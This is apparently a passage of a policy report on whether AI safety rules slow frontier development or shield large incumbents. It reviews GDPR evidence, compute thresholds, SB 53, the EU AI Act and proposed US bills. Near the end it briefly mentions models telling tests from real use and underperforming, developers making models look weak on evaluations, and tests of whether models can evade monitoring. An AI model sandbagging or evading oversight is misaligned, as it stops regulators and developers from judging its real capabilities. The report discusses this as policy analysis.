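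But this assumes the follower would have tested its model anyway. If it had planned to skip the tests because they were too expensive to devise, and now runs them because they are free, it releases its model four weeks later and the gap grows from 26 weeks to 30. Sharing safety tests therefore shortens a leader's lead over rivals that would have tested anyway, but may lengthen its lead over rivals that would not have, if customers or a common rule give them a reason to use the tests.

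## Do safety rules protect large incumbents?

Voluntary tests and certificates can help smaller AI developers catch up. Binding rules may hold them back, and critics often say that this is the rules' purpose. These critics claim both that compliance costs weigh more on small firms, which can happen without anyone intending it, and that incumbents shape rules to keep rivals out, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Researchers test the claim about costs by comparing small and large firms before and after a rule takes effect. To test the claim about capture, they need to know what companies asked for and whether the companies got it.

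Whether large companies lobby for a rule and whether it benefits them are separate questions. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken Europe's data protection law, yet the largest of them seem to have gained market share when it took effect. A company can also lobby for a rule to hurt its competitors, but lawmakers may then exempt those competitors.

### Small and large firms under Europe's data protection law

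The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied rule on digital firms. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. It limits what firms may do with personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data firms hold about them. The maximum fine is 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum is therefore a larger share of revenue for small firms than for large ones. A firm with annual revenue of €10 million could be fined up to twice that amount, although regulators have to keep fines proportionate.

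#### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues were more worried about the loss of new apps. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and will remove it if compliance would cost more, so the apps that leave are mostly ones that few people use. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps seem to have included about the usual share of successes, not just failures. The researchers estimated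 that app users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributed most of the departures to Google's large clear-out of outdated and poor-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before enforcement began. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, roughly continuing an earlier decline. The original study had no comparison group that could separate the effect of the law from that of the clear-out.

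The critique seriously weakens the claim about departures. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half. But that fall started in 2017, when Apple began rejecting apps made from commercial templates. In Janßen and colleagues' 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it probably understates the damage. The law very likely reduced the number of new apps, but probably by less than 47%.

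#### Less money for young companies

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used difference-in-differences to compare venture investment in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American deals. The fall was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and 34% for deals at the earliest stage of funding. The effects were strongest in GDPR's first six months, though some lasted through the next six.

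If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, this comparison would exaggerate the damage, because it would count both the European loss and the American gain. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so this is less of a concern. But something other than the law might have made Europe less attractive to investors in 2018.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, addressed this with a *triple-difference* design, which adds a comparison between industries. Suppose European deals fell by 30% relative to American ones in industries that use a lot of personal data, and by 10% in other industries. Only the extra 20 percentage points would count as the law's effect. By this stricter test, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. American investors without a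 local partner may have found it hardest to judge what European regulators would accept.

#### Websites kept their largest suppliers

Most websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising, video and visitor statistics, and many of these suppliers collect personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, each time appearing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

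| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Concentration can rise even when the largest firm loses customers. Suppose a large supplier serves 60 websites and its small rivals serve 40 between them. If the large supplier loses 3 and the small ones lose 12, total use falls by 15%, but the large supplier's share rises from 60% to 67%. The actual market changed in this way, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase in concentration. Concentration rose whether or not websites asked visitors for consent, so the websites themselves were choosing the larger suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer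 a large supplier because its product is better or seems less likely to get them into legal trouble.

The early changes are convincing evidence of the law's effect, because three quarters of the fall in use happened within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so without the law they might have used more by December than in May. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the rule. In that case, stricter enforcement might have made the concentration last.

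#### Small firms brought fewer new things to market

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used survey answers from 6,190 German firms between 2011 and 2020. About 36% of firms said data protection rules had affected their innovation, mostly for the worse. The researchers compared these firms with similar ones that reported no effect. They counted a product as incremental if it was new only to the firm, and as radical if new to the firm's market.

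| Firms | Incremental products, share of sales | Radical products, share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Fewer than 20 employees | +1.8 points (weak evidence) | −1.6 points |
| 20 to 99 employees | +2.2 points (weak evidence) | No clear change |
| 100 or more employees | No clear change | No clear change |
| Up to 15 years old | +3.2 points | −3.0 points |

Total sales of new products did not change significantly. But the fall in sales of radical products was large relative to their earlier share of the affected firms' sales, which was only about 2%. Blind and colleagues think firms had to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left them with less time and money to develop new ones.

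The comparison relies on managers' opinions, and a manager whose project failed might blame the law. But the two groups of firms followed similar trends before 2018, and the researchers found no effect when they pretended the law had started in 2014 or 2016.

These results are good evidence that compliance costs hurt small firms more than large ones. Blind and colleagues also cite two earlier studies which found that the law reduced small firms' sales, and especially their profits, but not those of large firms. The evidence conflicts on which kinds of companies were most affected, though. Venture investment fell most in companies that sell to consumers, while the German shift away from radical products appeared only in industries that sell to other businesses.

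#### Why AI safety rules might work differently

The GDPR restricted the user data that apps relied on to sell advertising. Advertising brought in more than two thirds of app revenue, and it is worth less when the advertiser knows less about the user. A rule that requires an AI developer to test for dangerous capabilities adds a cost but doesn't affect the developer's main source of income unless the model fails. Such a rule could therefore do less damage to small firms than the GDPR did.

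The GDPR also applied to firms of almost every size, while most proposals for frontier AI exempt small developers. Its requirements were vague too, and Jia and colleagues suggest that investors held back partly because nobody knew what regulators in different countries would accept. A safety rule could avoid some of this uncertainty by including a published test instead of just telling developers to "manage serious risks".

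The preference for large suppliers is more likely to carry over to AI. A hospital that could be liable for a faulty AI system might choose the best-known developer for the same reason that websites kept Google. Exempting small developers would not reduce this preference, and could strengthen it if buyers assumed that nobody had checked the exempt products. A cheap, voluntary test might help small developers more.

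### Why some French firms stop at 49 employees

Exemptions can also discourage growth. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and meet several other requirements. France has an unusually large number of firms just below that size. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines whether these firms also innovate less.

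Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, in what the three economists call an "innovation valley". This could have other causes, such as less ambitious managers at firms that stay at 49. So the economists also looked at how exporters responded to growth in their existing foreign markets, which a single French firm can hardly influence. Firms usually innovated more when their markets grew, but those just below the threshold responded much less. They seem to have passed up opportunities so that they wouldn't cross it.

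Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from larger firms, which innovated less because the rules reduced their reward for growing. The firms that stopped at 49 employees are the most visible sign of the problem but account for little of the loss. The 5.7% figure depends heavily on the model, but the weak response to growing markets was observed directly in the data.

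Only incremental innovation declined. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a firm €100,000 a year. An improvement that would take it from 48 employees to 52 and add €60,000 to its annual profit is not worth making, but an invention that would take it to 200 employees and add €2 million still is. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists explain that a firm choosing to innovate anyway will "swing for the fence" to avoid landing just above the threshold. They measured how radical a patent was by how often later patents cited it and by how unusual its wording was, and found the same pattern with both measures.

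In Germany, the GDPR had the opposite effect and reduced radical innovation. The two studies define radical innovation differently, but the rules also differed. The GDPR applied to small firms and took up money and staff that they might have used to develop something new. The French rules did not apply to small firms until they grew. If this explanation is right, an exemption protects the most ambitious small firms, and the burden falls mainly on those that would have grown only a little.

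### Would an exemption help small AI developers?

Lawmakers can exempt small AI developers by setting a threshold for revenue or for the computing power used to train a model. California's 2025 law uses both to determine which developers face its strictest requirements. Either kind of threshold could protect new developers or discourage them from growing. It could also make little difference, because training already costs so much.

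Fixed compliance costs are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so an exemption from them mainly helps AI spread and keeps more small competitors in the market.

Delay could hurt a new company building frontier models more than paperwork does. A large company that has to wait two months for approval still earns money from its other products, while a start-up with a single model has to pay its staff and rent computers with no income. In Rogers's study of medical devices, the firms with the least experience of review gained the most when review became lighter.

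A computing threshold could cause a milder version of what happened in France. Suppose the threshold is equivalent to a $100 million training run. A developer planning to spend $103 million could cut the run by 3% and avoid the rule with almost no loss of capability, since large gains usually require several times as much computing power. A developer planning to spend $1 billion would go ahead. The threshold would do little to slow frontier progress, but it would leave a cluster of models just below it that nobody had to test. As training methods improved, models below the threshold would become more capable. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller developers, or find another way to decide which models to test.

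A safety rule that applies only above a revenue threshold would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no sales, however powerful its models were. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was founded in 2024 and raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Exempting such laboratories is good for new competitors but bad for safety.

Neither threshold is likely to discourage growth for long. A firm takes nearly seven years to go from 10% below a threshold to 10% above it if its revenue grows by 3% a year, but only three and a half months if its revenue doubles every year. Successful young AI companies usually grow quickly, and they would have to give up a great deal to stay small.

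The burden above the threshold probably matters more, as it did in France. Part of the French burden grows with payroll, so it keeps discouraging growth after a firm has crossed the line, whereas a fixed-price annual audit does not. A delay before every release is closer to the French case, because it costs more when the model is more valuable. To protect growing developers, lawmakers could phase in the requirements as firms get larger, and regulators could publish clear guidance. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite a European Commission survey in which many small firms said regulation constrained their innovation, but also found that guidance could help them innovate and expand.

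Small companies that build on a large developer's model could rely on the tests that developer has already done. This would save them money but make it harder to switch to a less established supplier.

### Do AI companies want rules that exclude their rivals?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an idea that became known as regulatory capture. A firm can gain even from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a safety rule costs a large developer $5 million a year but drives out competitors, and the developer earns $50 million in profit from their former customers. The developer then has good reason to lobby for the rule.

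The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this accusation against AI companies on a podcast in 2023, saying that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere campaigners argued for it. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has made the same case since. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, advocates for start-ups, or "little tech", in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, and the host describes regulatory capture as one of the dangers the firm wants to avoid.

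The accusation that safety rules protect large incumbents became more common in 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for tests before release and then for slower development of frontier AI. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture" on a podcast, according to Fortune (2026). On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. This is hearsay, and even if it is accurate, a prediction about AI's effects does not show why Amodei wants any particular rule.

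*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) names the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, is especially concerned with open models. In the interview *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he argues that they are critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few frontier laboratories came to dominate AI.

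Plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, as the headline of a 2026 Fortune article points out, but this does not answer the complaint that safety rules protect large firms from competition. An industry can thrive with very few firms in it. Flying became far safer and more popular under strict certification, and two companies now build most of the world's large airliners. Certification is only one of the reasons, since a new airliner costs billions to develop in any case.

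Most of the large AI companies have opposed binding safety rules, which would be odd if the rules were a way for them to form a cartel. Before the EU passed its AI Act, OpenAI lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, as documents obtained by Time magazine showed in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and in 2025 Anthropic endorsed a narrower one that became law.

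Despite this record, Anthropic could still be acting in its own interest, since it might want rules that its larger competitors don't. But a company trying to keep out small rivals would probably oppose exemptions for them, and Amodei's proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power. The critics also have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and in 2025 it and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates who favour light regulation.

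American companies have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took or what wording they asked for. The best evidence therefore comes from public letters and leaked or released documents, which are incomplete.

Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can comply by switching it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The requirement could therefore exclude open-weight developers above the threshold, including some of the closest competitors of companies like Anthropic. It has a real safety purpose, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can withdraw it, but it would also greatly benefit Anthropic commercially. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict between safety and competition by requiring stricter tests before open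 releases instead of ruling them out.

Slowing the frontier might not protect the leader either. If every developer had to stop at the same level of capability, those behind could catch up. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", the leader pauses while the follower continues at full speed. But if all developers had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would keep its place. The kind of slowdown Anthropic supports is therefore relevant to some critics' suspicion that it wants to preserve its lead.

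### What fewer rivals would do to the race

A rule that removed some of the leading AI developer's rivals would give the leader less reason to hurry. Suppose the leader wants to spend two extra months on safety tests. If its only rival is six months behind, it can do so and stay ahead. But if it has five rivals following at one-month intervals, the closest would overtake it and the second would draw level.

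But the rules that burden small firms most would mainly remove companies far behind the frontier, which would hardly affect the leader's decision. To substantially reduce the pressure to race, a rule would have to drive out developers close behind the leader, and even that might not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and both still race at full speed if they think the risk of disaster is low.

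The harm from having fewer rivals is easier to predict. The remaining developers could charge more, and customers who distrusted one would have few alternatives. The developers would also be harder to regulate. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depended on models from two developers, a regulator's threat to withdraw one of those models would be no more credible than the threat to halt American car production over the 1975 exhaust limits.

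## What do current AI safety rules require, and have they delayed anything?

The AI safety laws now in force mostly require developers to document how they manage risks, publish some of that documentation and report serious incidents. None limits how fast a developer may improve its models. China's rules can delay a public release, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to restrict a model's access to its market. But as far as the public record shows, when leading American developers have held something back for safety, they have nearly always done so voluntarily. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would directly affect the speed of development, but none has passed.

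### What developers must do at each stage

A rule can apply before training, before internal use, before public release, or after release. A rule that applies only at release leaves the developer free to use a new model internally, and the gap between internal and public models can be large. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes charts Anthropic published in December that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the best model on sale.

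| Stage | Binding rules | Voluntary US commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Training | EU: notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training |
| Internal use | California: regular summaries of the risks | Keep an internal team that checks the controls |
| Release | California: a public report on the model. EU: documentation and risk assessment. China: security assessment and filing | Offer the government a 30-day review |
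| After release | California, New York and EU: incident reports. Illinois: yearly outside audit from 2028 | Hire an external auditor and report to a board committee |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it.

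SB 53 could slow development because it requires a developer to follow its own framework. If a developer has written that it will stop training at a certain level of danger, California can fine it for continuing. But the developer chooses the level, and can change it if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about every hour. Because it can be fined for breaking its commitments, a cautious developer may have a reason to promise less than it would have without the law.

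New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have delayed a launch. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January and adds the yearly audit.

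The EU's requirements are more detailed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice promise to set their own limits on acceptable risk, as companies do in California, and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them. But the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for the company with $10 billion in revenue.

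The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone other duties. Those for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponed duties concern what businesses do with AI, so they would mainly affect diffusion. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

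China's rules come closest to premarket approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules can delay a chatbot's public release for months, as they did with Baidu's, but they exempt research and internal use, so the developer can train its next model in the meantime.

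### Voluntary rules in Washington

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give security agencies access, up to 30 days before release, to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had still not published it.

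The review may be less voluntary than it looks. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed how voluntary it is as an open question, along with what counts as a frontier model. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, American developers may already be waiting for something like permission. Outsiders can't measure any wait, because the government publishes neither its criteria nor its review times.

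Keeping review criteria secret could itself cause delay, because AI developers cannot prepare evidence for criteria they have not seen. Published guidance shortened the wait for medical devices. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework, so many smaller companies could not prepare as large ones could.

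On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that governments might later turn these measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

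The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to hire their auditors, form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep every promise on time and still release a new model before any auditor had reported on it.

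### Bills that would limit speed

Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compared them in early December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
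| Before release | The government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
| Before internal use | No comparable test reported | No comparable test reported | Evaluators test the model |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | No | No | The regulator can require them |

The MONITOR Act would introduce premarket approval. The SAFE draft goes further and would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs such as computing power. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Dario Amodei proposed similar principles for legislation in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier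 Essay*. They include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

None of the three bills was law in early December. The SAFE draft is the only one with a Republican backer. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November but have not formally introduced the bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. The SAFE draft's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately after it became law, but most of its other measures would take another 18 months to apply. That is long enough for three generations of models if a new one arrives every six months.

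The proposed legislation has changed since September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have given the federal government power over model releases and overridden state AI laws. None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws, so a developer could have to follow both federal and state rules.

A limit on capabilities could work in at least two ways. A regulator could let each developer's best model gain up to 10 points a year on an agreed index. A developer that gained all 10 by August would then have to wait until January, whatever it learned about safety in the meantime. Alternatively, the regulator could let the developer continue as soon as its monitoring catches 99% of planted attempts at deception, so the pause would last only as long as that takes, perhaps two months. The second kind of limit rewards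 a developer for doing the safety work quickly, but only if the test is hard to game.

### How a rule identifies a frontier model

Most AI safety rules pick out frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. A common approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of internal values the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training data. A model with 400 billion active values and 40 trillion pieces of text takes about 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is just under California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and far above the EU's, which presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>.

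The great advantage of this measure is that a developer knows the figure before training begins, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. The figure is also hard to fake on a large scale because the computers cost so much. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

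In December 2026, however, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. California's definition also counts those stages, so these models fall below its threshold.

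Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53. According to one reply to that post, the statement is consistent with its largest models having used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models above that threshold, so a company can release a powerful model below it without one.

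IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants rules that burden its rivals, though outsiders can't check whether its training is more efficient.

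A lower threshold would help only for a while. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to build a model that would once have taken 9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset about two years of this progress, and then the regulator would have to cut it again. SB 53 provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

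#### Could a rule measure ability instead?

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, and that no developer cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. It is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

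Pretraining loss reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so it would capture some of the progress that a count of operations leaves out. But it doesn't reflect gains from the second stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

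Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for successful results. That might create new safety problems without exceeding the limit. He would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successor. He would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratory's work.

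A limit based on capability test scores would give AI developers an unusual incentive to make their models look weak, which they could easily do by testing them without the best tools or instructions. Volkswagen cheated under a pollution limit to make its cars look clean. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might also underperform without anyone telling it to. A sensible rule would probably use computing power to decide which models need attention early, and evaluators inside the company to judge what those models can do.

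### What compliance costs

Official cost estimates exist mainly for ordinary uses of AI. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that for a high-risk system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, predicted a much larger burden of €31 billion over five years and a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. It had used cost figures from CEPS, another think tank, whose researchers objected that the figures applied only to high-risk systems, and only to firms not already doing any of the required work. All these estimates are forecasts made before the EU's AI Act was finalized, and the duties they cover have still not taken effect.

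There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the EU's duties for the most capable models cost a frontier developer, but the rules' thresholds allow a rough comparison. The earlier example of $5 million a year for audits, documents and staff would be 1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million line and far less for the largest developers. It would also be about 4% of the cost of a single training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even if the paperwork cost five times as much, it would hardly slow the largest developers.

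A training run at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million on the assumptions above, so the same $5 million is more than a third of that cost. The EU has no revenue test to exempt a small company that trains such a model. If US lawmakers lowered their threshold and wanted to protect smaller developers, they would therefore need to keep the revenue test.

No causal study estimates how SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's duties for general-purpose models have affected investment. Two of these laws have applied for less than two years, and the third does not apply yet. They cover a handful of companies, there is no similar group outside the rules for comparison, and AI spending has risen sharply over the same period. The nearest evidence is the European data protection studies, which found a fall in venture deals, but they concern a law that restricted how start-ups earned money.

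One causal study measures the effects of an abrupt restriction on AI. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT in the country for about a month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block increased. This is evidence that a sudden ban briefly disrupts users, but it has little bearing on rules that require a report.

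### Which delays can anyone point to?

Developers have held back models for safety several times, usually without any law telling them to.

| Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Released the full model nearly nine months after announcing it |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | Spent more than six months after training on making it safer |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Postponed an open-weight release from July to August for more safety tests |
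| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Limited access to selected organisations because of its hacking ability |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | Delayed the start of training by at least six weeks |

The last case is the most relevant to frontier progress, because the developer delayed training and not just release. Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that contain it. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) drew attention to the passage on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

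It is hard to tell how much this slowed Anthropic. A single pause does not slow later work, and the company can look for better methods during it. Outsiders also cannot know whether the run would otherwise have begun in November.

Safety concerns more often change a product than delay its launch. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, including filters and monitoring, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Preparing those safeguards takes time, but companies can do much of the work during training.

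System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, describe many tests but rarely include how long they took. The available figures suggest that testing periods have become shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before its release that month. Automation explains part of the change, since computers can now run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But developers also spent less time on each test while governments were writing AI safety laws, and none of the American or European laws sets a minimum testing time.

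The clearest delays from binding rules are therefore in getting products to users. China's filing process delayed the public release of chatbots, and some companies have withheld products from Europe. Neither is evidence that a developer trained its next model later.

### More like a management standard than a drug approval

Unlike drug companies, AI developers in California, New York and the EU can release a product without a regulator's approval and answer questions about it afterwards. China requires clearance, but mainly for what chatbots tell the public. The MONITOR Act would make American rules for AI much more like those for drugs.

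AI rules resemble the American car pollution targets even less. No current AI law sets a target that developers can meet only by inventing something new, such as a minimum reliability for detecting deception by their own models. The SAFE draft's limits on growth would hold capabilities back without requiring anyone to improve safety, unless the regulator tied them to a safety milestone.

Current AI safety rules most closely resemble ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary AI management standard. Under SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord, a company must write a risk policy, assign people to carry it out and let someone check, but it largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The laws add publicity and penalties. The current rules will therefore probably have much the same effect as the standard, with cautious customers adopting AI somewhat faster and almost no change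 at the frontier.

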